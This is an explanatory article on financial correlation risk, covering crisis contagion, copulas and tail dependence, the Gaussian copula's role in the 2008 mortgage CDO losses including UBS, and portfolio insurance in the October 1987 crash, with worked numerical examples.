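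The correction also assumes that the shock runs in one direction and that no common cause moves both markets. In *Some Contagion, Some Interdependence*, Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia relaxed this by allowing part of Hong Kong's volatility to be purely local. Local volatility should weaken the correlation with other markets, so a correlation that rises anyway is stronger evidence that the link has changed. They found contagion in 5 of 17 countries. The title *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* is therefore too strong, though volatility did produce much of the apparent rise in correlations.

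### Who the dispute matters to

An investor who owns both assets loses money either way. Suppose $100 million is split equally between *x* and *y* from the example above. The one-day 99% VaR is $2.01 million in normal times and $3.63 million after the volatility of *x* doubles, if the link between the two assets stays the same. An analyst who updated both volatilities but left the correlation at 0.5 would get $3.37 million, so failing to update the volatilities is a much larger error than failing to update the correlation.

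The cause matters more to someone who is hedging. An owner of *y* can cancel the influence of *x* by selling half as much *x*, leaving only noise with a volatility of 0.87%. If the link is constant, the leftover volatility stays at 0.87% however much *x* moves. If the crisis also doubles the effect of *x* on *y*, the hedge is too small and the leftover volatility rises to 1.32%. *The "Big C"* (Forbes, 2012), a later survey, uses "interdependence" for high correlations at all times and "contagion" for spillovers from extreme negative events. This definition of contagion is closer to an investor's concern because it does not require the link to have changed.

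### Losses move together more than gains do

Longin and Solnik (2000), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, avoided the bias by comparing the data in the tails with what a normal distribution would predict there. They looked only at months in which two markets both fell, or both rose, beyond a threshold. Under a joint normal distribution, the correlation in those months declines as the threshold becomes more extreme. If the overall correlation is 0.80, it falls to 0.48 beyond one standard deviation and 0.14 beyond four, and it eventually approaches zero.

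Longin and Solnik used monthly returns from 1959 to 1996 for the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. The correlation between American and British shares was 0.52 overall, 0.68 among losses beyond 10%, and 0.19 among gains above 10%, which was close to the 0.21 expected under a normal distribution. With the thresholds they judged best for each market, the average correlation between the United States and the other four countries was 0.51 for losses and 0.12 for gains. The difference was statistically significant for every country except Japan.

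High volatility alone cannot explain this result, because large gains involve as much volatility as large losses. The October 1987 crash does not explain it either, since Britain alone had 29 months with losses beyond 8%. But few observations fall beyond the most extreme thresholds, and 38 years of monthly data contain only a handful of separate bear markets.

The same asymmetry exists within a single country. Ang and Chen, in *Asymmetric Correlations of Equity Portfolios*, compared groups of American shares with the whole market from July 1963 to December 1998, mainly using weekly returns. When a group and the market were both falling, their correlation averaged about 88%, compared with the 76% a normal distribution would predict. In rising markets, correlations did not differ significantly from those predicted by a normal distribution. The asymmetry was larger for small companies and for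 shares that had recently done badly. It was also significant for utilities and oil companies, which investors often buy for protection in a downturn.

Ang and Chen considered a hypothetical investor who divides money between two risky assets and a safe one and wrongly assumes that returns are normally distributed. If the true downside correlation is ten percentage points higher than that assumption implies, the investor holds too much in risky assets whenever correlations are high. This mistake is as bad for the investor as losing about 1.2% of their wealth at the outset.

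Regime-switching models came closest to the data of those Ang and Chen tried, although none reproduced the whole asymmetry. Boyer and colleagues had recommended this kind of model for a fair test. The two lines of research are compatible. Raw crisis correlations exaggerate the change in correlation, but a normal model with one fixed correlation still understates how often large losses coincide.

### Copulas and tail dependence

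A single correlation cannot describe a link that is stronger for large losses than for ordinary days. A copula can. The analyst first converts each return into its percentile, a number between 0 and 1 that gives its rank among all possible returns on that asset. The copula *C* is the joint distribution of those percentiles. As Ruppert (2011), in *Copulas*, explains, a theorem by Sklar allows any joint distribution to be split in this way:

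Pr[*Y*₁ ≤ *y*₁ and *Y*₂ ≤ *y*₂] = *C*(*F*₁(*y*₁), *F*₂(*y*₂))

Here *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the separate distributions of the two returns. An analyst can therefore choose a fat-tailed distribution for each asset and separately choose how the assets move together. The second choice matters as much as the first, because two fat-tailed assets joined by a normal copula will rarely have their worst days at the same time.

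Tail dependence measures this. It is the probability that one asset has a return in its worst fraction *q*, given that the other does, as *q* shrinks towards zero:

λ = lim *C*(*q*, *q*)/*q*

For the normal copula λ is zero at any correlation below one. For a t copula, which comes from the joint version of Student's t distribution, with ν degrees of freedom,

λ = 2 × *T*(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

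where *T* is the cumulative t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With four degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, λ is about 0.25. Even at zero correlation it is 0.08. In a joint t distribution both assets share the same random volatility, so a turbulent day tends to be turbulent for both.

The limit never occurs in practice, so the table compares the two copulas at probabilities that a risk manager might use. Both columns use a correlation of 0.5.

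| Chance that the second asset is also in its worst *q*, given that the first is | Normal copula | t copula, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 1% | 13% | 29% |
| *q* = 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| In the limit | 0 | 25% |

Both assets suffer a one-in-a-thousand daily loss on the same day about once in 74 years under the normal copula and about once in 15 years under the t copula. Yet ten years of daily data would hardly distinguish the two copulas. The first asset's worst 1% of days would number about 25, and the second asset should also have one of its worst 1% of days on roughly three of them under the normal copula and seven under the t copula. Before 2008, many banks and rating agencies used the normal copula to value pools of loans.

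The t copula treats joint gains and joint losses alike, which conflicts with the findings on shares. The Clayton copula, another of the families that Ruppert describes, can have a λ of 0.25 for losses and zero for gains. To use that flexibility, the analyst must make a further assumption about a part of the distribution with very little data.

### Two hedges that failed

For most of the two decades before 2022, American government bonds tended to rise when shares fell. In 2008 the S&P 500 lost 37%, including dividends, while the main index of American investment-grade bonds gained 5%. A portfolio with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds lost about 20%. In 2022 shares lost only 18%, but the bond index lost 13%, and the same portfolio lost 16%. Inflation had reached 9%, and the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from near zero to above 4% within the year, which reduced the value of both shares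 and bonds.

The volatility effect cannot explain this failure. In the formula of Boyer and colleagues, selecting turbulent periods can change a correlation's strength but not its sign, and the correlation between shares and bonds went from negative to positive. An analyst with data from the 1970s and 1980s, when inflation was high and the correlation was mostly positive, would have had some warning. An estimate based on the twenty years up to 2021 would still have had the wrong sign, even though that period included two severe bear markets in shares.

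In April 2025 Treasuries first worked as a hedge against falling shares and then stopped. President Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April, and over the next two days the S&P 500 fell by 10.5%. The yield on ten-year Treasuries dropped from 4.20% to 4.01%, so their price rose. By 8 April shares had fallen another 1.8%, but the yield had climbed to 4.26%, and by 11 April it was 4.48%. The rise of almost half a percentage point in a week took nearly 4% off the price of a ten-year bond.

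The dollar, which investors often buy in a crisis, fell too. Between 2 and 11 April, American shares lost about 5% in dollars and about 10% in euros. A European fund that had left its dollars unhedged, expecting the currency to cushion a fall in shares, lost on both. The shock this time came from American policy, which gave foreign investors a reason to sell all three assets together. The episode lasted days, so it provides little evidence of how the three will move in the next crisis. But it shows that a hedge can fail from one week to the next.

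### Choosing correlations for a risk estimate

One option is to replace the calm-period volatilities and correlations with those from a past crisis, which captures any tendency of losses to coincide. But this prepares the firm only for a similar crisis. A firm using correlations from 2008 would have counted on bonds for protection in 2022, when bonds and stocks fell together. Crises are also short, so they provide little data for estimating correlations. A portfolio of 100 holdings has 4,950 correlations, and with only 60 days of returns, some combinations of holdings will appear to have no risk because there are more holdings than days.

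Raising the correlations by hand is also difficult because they must be consistent with one another. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. Setting it lower can give a portfolio a negative calculated variance.

A factor model needs far fewer estimates. It treats each return as the effect of a few common influences, such as the share market or interest rates, plus noise specific to that holding. In the 100-share portfolio with a correlation of 0.1, a single market factor with a volatility of 0.95% accounts for a tenth of each share's variance. If the factor's volatility triples and the noise stays the same, the correlation rises to 0.5 and the portfolio's VaR rises from $2.30 million to $6.65 million. The analyst can therefore calculate a crisis correlation from the model instead of guessing one. The model can underestimate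 joint losses if it leaves out a factor because it hardly moved in the data, such as inflation before 2021. It can also do so if a common owner has to sell unrelated assets together, which was part of LTCM's trouble in 1998.

The simplest choice is to assume a correlation near one, which amounts to adding up the VaR of each holding. For the 100 shares this gives $6.98 million, as shown in the last row of the first table. This total is a sensible upper limit for an investor who only owns assets, provided the volatilities are high enough for a crisis and the returns are roughly normally distributed.

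For a hedged portfolio, assuming a correlation of one is the most dangerous choice because it gives the lowest estimate of risk. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of one asset and has sold short $100 million of a similar one, each with a daily volatility of 1%. At a correlation of one, the VaR is zero. At 0.95 it is $0.74 million, at 0.7 it is $1.80 million, and at zero it is $3.29 million. The fund should therefore test a fall in the correlation between the two, while an investor relying on bonds to offset shares should test a rise. A bank with thousands of positions has to find out whether a rise or a fall in correlations would increase its risk before it can choose a cautious estimate.

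Assuming a correlation of one is also a poor everyday rule. It treats a portfolio of 100 different companies' shares as being as risky as a single share of equal volatility, so a trading desk with a risk limit calculated that way would have no reason to diversify.

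## The Gaussian copula and the mortgage losses of 2008

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with weak credit records. American lenders made about $97 billion of them in 1996 and roughly $600 billion in 2006, and sold most of them to investors. To turn these loans into bonds that cautious investors would buy, banks and rating agencies had to estimate how many borrowers would default at the same time. They usually did this with the normal copula described in the previous section, which is better known in finance as the Gaussian copula. After the crash, a magazine article blamed the formula for Wall Street's collapse.

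### From mortgages to tranches

A bank moves several thousand mortgages into a separate company, which pays for them by issuing bonds. The company ranks the bonds in tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, and a higher one loses nothing until losses have used up the tranches below it. If every bond instead had an equal claim on the borrowers' payments, each would be as risky as the average mortgage.

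*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the effect with two loans, each of which pays $1 unless it defaults, in which case it pays nothing. Each has a 10% chance of default. The junior tranche pays $1 only if both borrowers repay. The senior tranche pays $1 unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 1% of the time and the junior tranche 19%. If the borrowers always default together, the senior tranche fails 10% of the time, as often as the junior.

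Few investors want a bond with a 19% chance of failing, but the bank can repeat the process by combining the junior tranche with one from another pair of loans and ranking the claims again. If defaults are independent, the new senior tranche fails only 3.6% of the time, which makes it safer than the original loans even though it is built from the riskiest parts of two pools.

A company that pools debts in this way and issues tranches against them is a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. Many CDOs held the middle tranches, typically rated BBB, of mortgage pools. According to Coval and colleagues, the share of CDOs (by value) that held other structured securities rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006. About 60% of structured products worldwide had the top rating, AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. AAA corporate bonds had a 0.19% chance of default over ten years, according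 to historical data from Fitch, one of the three main rating agencies.

### The one-factor model

The simplest version of the Gaussian copula gives each borrower *i* a score:

*X*ᵢ = √ρ × *M* + √(1 − ρ) × *Z*ᵢ

*M* is a factor common to all borrowers, such as the state of the housing market. *Z*ᵢ is specific to one borrower and covers events like illness or job loss. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between any two borrowers' scores is ρ. A borrower defaults if their score falls below a threshold, which the analyst sets to match the average default rate *p*. For a *p* of 5%, the threshold is −1.645.

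In a very large pool private luck averages out, so the default rate depends only on *M*:

default rate = Φ((Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √ρ × *M*) ÷ √(1 − ρ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The worst 1% of cases begins at *M* = −2.326. At that value, with an average default rate *p* of 5% and a ρ of 0.1, the expression in the outer brackets is (−1.645 + 0.736) ÷ 0.949 = −0.958, which gives a default rate of 17%. Raising ρ to 0.3 increases this rate to 33%, and also raising *p* to 10% increases it to about 50%.

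To see the effect on tranches, suppose lenders recover half of each defaulted loan. The mortgage pool has a junior tranche that absorbs losses of up to 6% of the pool, a mezzanine (middle) tranche that absorbs losses between 6% and 12%, and a senior tranche that absorbs losses above 12%. A CDO buys the mezzanine tranches of many such pools and issues its own tranches, divided at the same percentages. All the pools depend on the same common factor.

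| Average default rate and ρ | Default rate in the worst 1% of cases | Chance of a loss on the pool's senior tranche | Chance of a loss on the CDO's senior tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 0.1 | 17% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 5%, 0.3 | 33% | 2.7% | 9% |
| 10%, 0.1 | 28% | 2.7% | 23% |
| 10%, 0.3 | 50% | 10% | 26% |

The CDO's senior tranche starts to lose money when the default rate passes about 13%. At 24%, every mezzanine tranche is worthless, and so is the whole CDO, but the senior tranche of the original pool has lost nothing. An error in the average default rate, *p*, also affects the CDO more than an error in the correlation, ρ. Doubling *p* from its value in the first row raises the chance of a loss on the CDO's senior tranche from 3% to 23%, while tripling ρ raises it only to 9%.

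Coval and colleagues simulated a much more favourable case, in which defaults in different pools are independent. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds, gave each bond a 5% chance of default over five years, and kept the same recovery rate and tranche boundaries. The mezzanine and senior tranches of the CDO built from the 40 mezzanine tranches both earned AAA ratings. Raising the bonds' default probability to 7.5% cut the CDO's mezzanine tranche from AAA to the BBB range. At 10% the mezzanine tranche lost half its expected payoff, and at 12.5% the senior tranche also dropped from AAA to a junk rating.

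The fall is so steep because the pools are independent, which keeps the combined loss on the 40 mezzanine tranches close to its average. That average is below 1% at first, but doubling the default probability raises it to between 8% and 9%, in the middle of the slice between 6% and 12%.

The default probabilities they report match a weight of 0.2 on the common factor, so their baseline "default correlation" of 0.20 corresponds to a ρ of only 0.04 in the formula above, not 0.2. At a ρ of 0.2, the senior tranche of each original pool would have about a 1% chance of loss over five years, roughly ten times what Fitch's figures imply for AAA. The structure was therefore even more fragile than their baseline suggests.

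### Where the inputs came from

In *On Default Correlation* (2000), David Li, a statistician at the RiskMetrics Group, used market prices, such as those of risky bonds, to estimate when each borrower might default. He then joined these estimates with a copula, with the correlation between borrowers as a separate input. He also showed that CreditMetrics, an existing method for loan portfolios, was equivalent to using the normal copula.

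Traders in corporate CDOs later took the correlation from market prices too, by solving for the ρ at which the formula reproduced a tranche's price. This method compares tranches consistently, but it only recovers other traders' beliefs about risk. Salmon (2009) attacked the formula in the magazine article *Recipe for Disaster*, objecting that the market for default insurance was less than a decade old and had existed only while house prices were soaring.

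The rating agencies had to choose their own assumptions for mortgage securities, and their standard CDO software used versions of the same copula. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) disagreed considerably about default correlations and even about the quality of the underlying debts. Yet the two agencies typically approved AAA tranches of the same size. An agency tended to adjust its own result upwards when a competitor had more lenient assumptions.

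Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, argues that the correlations were too low because they came from a period of rising house prices. When prices are rising, a homeowner who loses a job can usually sell the house and repay the loan, or borrow more against it. The few who default have suffered unusual personal misfortune, so defaults look almost independent. When prices fall across the country, all borrowers lose both options at the same time.

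In March 2007 the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch about its model on a conference call. According to First Pacific's chief executive, whose account Coval and colleagues quote, Fitch's staff said the model assumed that house prices would keep rising by a low to mid single-digit percentage each year, as they had for fifty years. The model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for long, and would break down completely if they fell by 1% to 2% a year. With falls of 2%, the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. National house prices went on to fall by roughly a quarter. This was a form of the peso problem, although Fitch's staff could describe the event missing from their data when asked.

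The default probabilities were also unreliable because lending had changed. In *The Failure of Models that Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied subprime loans from 1997 to 2006. They found that as lenders sold more of their loans, the interest rates they charged depended increasingly on "hard" information that investors could see, such as credit scores. Lenders had less reason to ask how secure a borrower's job was. A model fitted to the earlier loans then predicted too few defaults among the later ones. The errors were systematic and affected borrowers with few documents, low credit scores or small down payments.

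In the 2015 version of the study, Rajan and colleagues add that lenders had an incentive to make loans that scored well on the reported measures even when unreported ones were poor. The same credit score therefore did not indicate the same risk in 2006 as in 1998, and more data from the 1990s would not have corrected for the change. "When incentives change, the link between the data and predicted outcomes changes", Rajan said in the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*.

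### How the AAA tranches turned out

In *Collateral Damage*, Cordell, Huang and Williams counted 727 CDOs backed by mortgages and similar assets that banks issued between 1999 and 2007, totalling $641 billion. They estimated that write-downs would reach $420 billion, or 65%. Worldwide, 60% of structured products were rated AAA. Even if the share was no higher among these CDOs, losses of 65% would have wiped out all the lower-rated tranches and at least 40% of the AAA ones. The historical default rate for AAA corporate bonds had suggested that an AAA security had about a one in 500 chance of defaulting within ten years.

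Cordell and his co-authors also explain how the losses became so concentrated. Banks could not sell many of the lower CDO tranches, so they put them into new CDOs. The same BBB mortgage bonds appeared in many CDOs, sometimes through credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a bond defaults. A buyer of several CDOs might therefore have been exposed to the same bonds several times.

By mid-2008, 27 of 30 AAA tranches in CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007 had been downgraded to junk. An index of BBB mortgage bonds from early 2007, which had traded as high as 98 cents on the dollar, had fallen to about 5 cents by August 2008. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), attribute 42% of all write-downs by financial institutions to CDOs of this type. By October 2008, these CDOs had cost Citigroup $34.1 billion, the insurer AIG $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion.

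### UBS and its super-senior tranches

The Swiss bank UBS wrote down $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008). About half, $21.7 billion, came from super-senior tranches, which rank above even the other AAA tranches of a CDO. UBS assembled CDOs, sold the lower tranches and kept the top ones, whose yields were too low to attract many buyers. The bank funded all its trading desks on the same cheap terms, so its CDO desk could borrow at a lower rate than the tranches paid. The margin was small, so the desk needed a very large position to earn much from it. By the start of the crisis, it held $50 billion of these tranches.

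In April 2008 UBS published a shareholder report on what had gone wrong. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a summary on Risk.net, records that the bank had based its VaR and stress tests on five years of "relatively positive growth" and had not analysed the risks specific to housing. As with the peso problem, five good years were weak evidence that a disaster was unlikely.

The AAA label gave UBS a reason to use the wrong data. Jorion, who had defended VaR against Taleb, writes that the bank assumed its AAA tranches would behave like AAA corporate bonds, which he calls "an act of blind faith in the credit rating". Corporate bonds had a long price history, which made the estimate look well founded. But a large company usually weakens over several years, while a CDO tranche can go from undamaged to worthless over a narrow range of default rates, such as 13% to 24% in the example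 above.

UBS also bought protection against the first 2% to 4% of losses on many of these positions and then treated them as fully hedged. Its shareholder report, quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*, explains that past price movements had suggested this would be enough. At the end of 2007, these hedged positions accounted for about 63% of the super-senior losses. Buying 4% protection on the entire $50 billion would have covered $2 billion of the eventual $21.7 billion in losses.

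Internal reports showed only net positions, so senior managers did not see holdings that the desk considered hedged. Staff had also discarded more severe assumptions in the risk models as unrealistic. UBS's research analysts were warning clients about subprime loans and gave a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but even they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. For most business lines, UBS did not limit the face value of such holdings. Such a limit, which Taleb had long recommended, would have restricted the loss.

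The bank's failures were mostly of this kind. Its risk managers could make them without calculating a copula themselves, because they received the formula's result as a AAA rating.

### Whether the formula was to blame

Salmon presents Li's formula as instrumental in the crash and says it was so convenient and profitable that people ignored warnings about its limits. The criticism is partly right, because the normal copula has no tail dependence and so makes mass defaults rarer than some alternatives do. With an average default rate of 5% and a ρ of 0.1, replacing the normal copula with the t copula of the previous section (four degrees of freedom) raises the default rate in the worst 1% of cases from 17% to 35%. Raising ρ to 0.3 within the normal copula has about the same effect. A cautious analyst could therefore have reached the same answer by changing either the copula or ρ, but someone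 with data from good years alone had little basis for choosing the higher figure.

The article is less convincing about what users of the formula believed. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) and a companion article draw on 114 interviews with market participants. Many of the modellers interviewed were highly critical of the Gaussian copula, and some did not regard it as a proper model. They kept using it because traders in different firms needed a common language for prices, and because banks had built it into their risk controls and bonus calculations. In *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game*, a response to the research, the data scientist O'Neil (2012) welcomed its attention to the pressures on modellers inside banks. People interviewed after a crash can sound more sceptical than they were at the time. Still, if the modellers knew about the faults, publishing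 a better formula would not have been enough to make banks adopt it.

Rating agencies did not always follow their models either. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007 and compared the AAA tranches that a leading agency approved with those its main model implied. In the working-paper version, they report that the approved tranches were on average 12.1% larger. The agency made the largest upward adjustments to CDOs for which its model allowed the least AAA debt. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, so the unadjusted model would have been more accurate than the ratings investors received.

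Following the model strictly would still have left large losses on mortgage CDOs. In the calculation above, with 60% of each CDO rated AAA and total write-downs of 65%, the AAA tranches lost at least 42%. Without the average adjustment, they would have made up about 54% of each CDO and lost at least 35%. The adjustments therefore increased the AAA losses, but most of the error came from the model and its inputs.

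The most important of those inputs was the future of house prices. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making sense of the subprime crisis*, read analysts' pre-crisis reports and found that most analysts understood what a fall in prices would do but thought one unlikely. Weaker lending standards mattered too, but Gerardi and colleagues calculate that these alone cannot explain the rise in foreclosures.

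According to a passage quoted by Econlib (2013), Lehman Brothers analysts had estimated that a pool of subprime loans would lose 11.1% in a "pessimistic" scenario, in which house prices stopped rising for a time, and 17.1% in a "meltdown", in which prices fell by 5% a year. Applied to the tranches in the example above, an 11.1% loss destroys 85% of a mezzanine tranche that absorbs losses between 6% and 12%. A CDO made entirely of such tranches would lose 85% of its assets, and its senior tranche would lose 83%. In the meltdown, the CDO would lose everything. The interest that borrowers pay gives a real mortgage pool some extra protection, but this calculation needs no copula, and a major bank already had the figures for it.

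Foote, Gerardi and Willen conclude that borrowers and investors made reasonable decisions given their beliefs about house prices, which turned out to be far too optimistic. They think financial innovation explains those beliefs no better than it explains the Dutch tulip bubble. Their account explains well why people bought houses and mortgage bonds, but it explains the AAA ratings less well. An investor who sees a 5% chance of a housing slump can still reasonably buy a risky bond if the yield is high enough. An AAA rating is harder to justify for a bond that would default in such a slump, because 5% is more than 25 times the ten-year default rate in Fitch's AAA record.

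## Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

In the mid-1980s, many American pension funds knew that shares were risky but bought more of them anyway, because they had a plan for selling if prices fell. The plan, marketed as portfolio insurance, was to sell shares or share-index futures in stages as the market fell, so that a fund's total loss would stay within a chosen limit. This could work only if somebody was willing to buy at every stage. In October 1987 many funds had to sell at once, and American shares suffered the largest one-day fall in their history.

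### Copying a put option

An investor who fears that a share will fall can buy a put option on it and choose the strike, the price below which the option pays. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes showed how to produce the same payoff without an option, by trading the share.

Fortune, an economist who explained the method in the *New England Economic Review* in 1995, starts with a share that costs $50 today and will be worth either $52.50 or $47.50 tomorrow. A put with a strike of $50 will then pay either nothing or $2.50. To copy it, a trader borrows half a share, sells it for $25 and adds $1.25 of their own, which makes $26.25 in cash. If the share rises, buying back the half share takes all the cash. If it falls, the half share costs $23.75 and the trader keeps $2.50. These payoffs match the put's, so the put should cost $1.25 (ignoring interest), however likely a fall is.

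Over a longer period, the trader repeats this at every step, changing the number of shares as the price moves. Black and Scholes assumed infinitely small steps. A fund that already owns shares does not need to borrow any. It holds fewer shares and more cash than it otherwise would, and sells more shares as prices fall.

Hayne Leland, a finance professor at Berkeley, proposed this for whole portfolios in a 1980 article. Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, says the article was apparently the first to use "portfolio insurance" in this sense. Leland, his colleague Mark Rubinstein and John O'Brien founded a firm in 1981 to sell the technique. Bookstaber (2017), in *The Crash of 1987*, recalls that the firm sent its clients trading instructions at the start of each day, and that competitors soon copied it. He ran such programs at Morgan Stanley for companies including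 Chrysler and Ford. Clients could have bought real puts, but exchanges limited the size of option positions much more tightly than futures positions.

### A $100 million fund after a 5% fall and a 20% gap

In the version of portfolio insurance that Dybvig teaches, the fund ends the period with the larger of a minimum amount and a fixed fraction of what it would have had if fully invested in the market. Suppose a $100 million fund wants at least $90 million in a year's time. If volatility is 20% a year and cash earns no interest, the Black–Scholes formula gives a fraction of 94.8%. In a good year, the fund therefore ends with 5.2% less than it would have had without the insurance.

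Let *A* be the current value of $94.8 million invested in shares at the start, σ the yearly volatility and *T* the number of years left. The fund should hold shares worth

*A* × Φ(*d*), where *d* = ln(*A*/90) ÷ (σ√*T*) + σ√*T*/2

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the start *d* is 0.36, so Φ(*d*) is 0.64 and the fund holds $60.7 million in shares. If shares fall 5% the next day, *A* drops to $90.1 million and *d* to 0.10, and the formula calls for only $48.7 million.

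| | Shares | Cash | Total | Portion in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $60.7 million | $39.3 million | $100 million | 61% |
| After a 5% fall, before selling | $57.7 million | $39.3 million | $97.0 million | 59% |
| After selling $9.0 million of shares | $48.7 million | $48.3 million | $97.0 million | 50% |
| After a 20% gap from the start, with no trade | $48.6 million | $39.3 million | $87.9 million | 55% |

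In the last row, the price drops by 20% before the fund can sell anything. The fund is then $2.1 million below its floor, and no later trade is guaranteed to bring it back. If it had been able to sell throughout the fall, it would have had about $91.8 million. With a real put, it would have had at least $90 million, provided the put's seller could pay, because the seller would have borne the loss from the gap.

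Sales can also become much larger as the insurance nears its end date. With one month left instead of a year, the same 5% fall would force this fund to sell about $28 million of shares.

### Assumptions that failed

Black and Scholes assumed that a trader can deal at every price between the old price and the new one. On the morning of 19 October, shares in two large companies did not trade until about 10:30, when they opened 17% and 19% below Friday's close.

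They also left out trading costs. Bookstaber writes that the gap between buying and selling prices for S&P futures rose to 20 times its normal size, so he had to choose between paying it and leaving his clients unprotected. Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, conceded that the crash had undermined two conditions every program depended on: continuous prices and low trading costs. He reported that most programs still kept their clients above the promised minimum, but that many did worse than expected.

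The volatility in the formula is a forecast, and an error in it is expensive. Each time shares fall 5% and recover, the fund in the table sells $9 million of shares at the lower price, misses their recovery and ends up about $0.5 million poorer. Higher volatility means more of these losses, so the protection costs $5.2 million at a volatility of 20%, as above, but about $12.4 million at 40%. Unlike the buyer of a put, a fund that copies one doesn't know the cost in advance. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) reports that the volatility implied by option prices was about 25% before the crash and reached about 150% on 20 October.

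The fourth assumption was that other investors would understand why insured funds were selling. An insured fund sells because its formula requires it, not because of bad news about the companies, so buyers who understood this would see a bargain. Bookstaber describes a fund manager in Boston who wanted more IBM shares and would have bought after a fall of half a point or a point. When IBM fell much further, the manager's firm stopped all buying until its managers could meet and work out what was wrong.

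Even without that fear, there may have been too few buyers. If $60 billion of funds had followed the formula above, a 5% fall would have required them to sell about $5.4 billion. Trading in S&P futures averaged roughly $10 billion a day in the month before the crash.

### 14–20 October 1987

The fullest account of the crash comes from the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady commission after its chairman, Nicholas Brady. It estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60–90 billion in assets, more than four times the amount at the start of 1987.

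The fall began on Wednesday 14 October, when the government announced a larger trade deficit than investors had expected and members of Congress proposed ending tax breaks for takeovers. Portfolio insurers, the firms and funds that ran these programs, sold mostly futures because these were cheaper to trade than shares.

| Day | Change in the Dow | Insurers' sales of futures |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 October | −3.8% | $0.5 billion |
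| Thursday 15 October | −2.4% | $1.0 billion |
| Friday 16 October | −4.6% | $2.1 billion |
| Monday 19 October | −22.6% | $4.0 billion |

By Friday evening, portfolio insurers had made less than $4 billion of the sales their programs called for. A typical program required a fund to sell more than 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall in the market, so the programs together called for at least $12 billion of sales. Over the weekend, an adviser told one client to sell 70% of its remaining shares. Other traders could guess that more sales were coming, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

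On Monday morning there were so many sell orders that many specialists, the dealers responsible for trading in particular shares on the New York Stock Exchange, could not open on time. By 10:00, Carlson reports, shares that made up 30% of the value of the S&P 500 had not traded. The published index still used their Friday prices, while futures in Chicago had already fallen, so futures looked far cheaper than shares. Arbitrageurs, who profit from such differences, placed orders to sell shares at whatever price they could get. Only when trading opened did they learn that prices were far lower than the index had led them to expect. They rushed to buy futures to cover themselves, which set off a brief rally.

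Renewed selling by portfolio insurers overwhelmed it before noon. One institution sold thirteen baskets of shares worth nearly $100 million each. Over the day, portfolio insurers accounted for more than 40% of futures trading, excluding trades by market makers, and three of them sold just under $2 billion of the $21 billion of shares sold in New York. Even so, the task force called their sales a small fraction of what the formulas required.

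In the afternoon the exchange's order system slowed down and some arbitrageurs stopped trading. Futures fell to 20 points, or about 8%, below the published share index, and on Tuesday the gap reached 40 points. Part of the gap was illusory because reports of trades in New York were running more than an hour late. *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), an article from the Boston Fed, gives out-of-date share prices as the main reason for the gap. Many investors still took it as a forecast of further falls. A fund that valued its holdings at the published index would also have overstated their value.

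By midday on Tuesday, rumours that a clearing house might fail had nearly caused credit in the market to break down. The Federal Reserve promised to supply cash and pressed banks to keep lending, and companies announced they would buy back their own shares. The Dow ended the day about 100 points higher.

### Whether portfolio insurance caused the crash

The task force described a cascade in which bad news lowered prices and led portfolio insurers to sell futures. Arbitrageurs spread the fall to shares, and the lower prices led to more sales by insurers and by traders trying to sell before them. Insurers had relied on an "illusion of liquidity", because selling had been easy only while few people wanted to sell.

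The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the S&P futures traded, appointed its own committee. The exchange had an obvious interest in the findings, though three of the four committee members were academics, including Scholes. Miller, Hawke and colleagues (1988), in *Final Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, argued that selling had hit New York and Chicago at the same time, and that late opening prices only made Chicago appear to lead. They calculated that portfolio insurers' futures sales were equivalent to 20–30% of all sales in New York, so other sellers mattered far more. They also found no reliable relation between price changes over 15-minute intervals and trading by pension funds and brokers in those intervals.

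That test is weaker than it looks, because if traders sold at 11:00 expecting insurers to sell at noon, the insurers' influence would show up in the wrong interval. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that fear of coming sales may have contributed as much to the crash as the sales themselves, and that this is difficult to document.

Leland and Rubinstein's simpler objection was that portfolio insurers' sales on 19 October came to only 0.2% of the value of American shares. They asked how sales that small could lower prices by 20%. Studies of individual companies suggest that selling 1% of the shares lowers the price by 1% at most.

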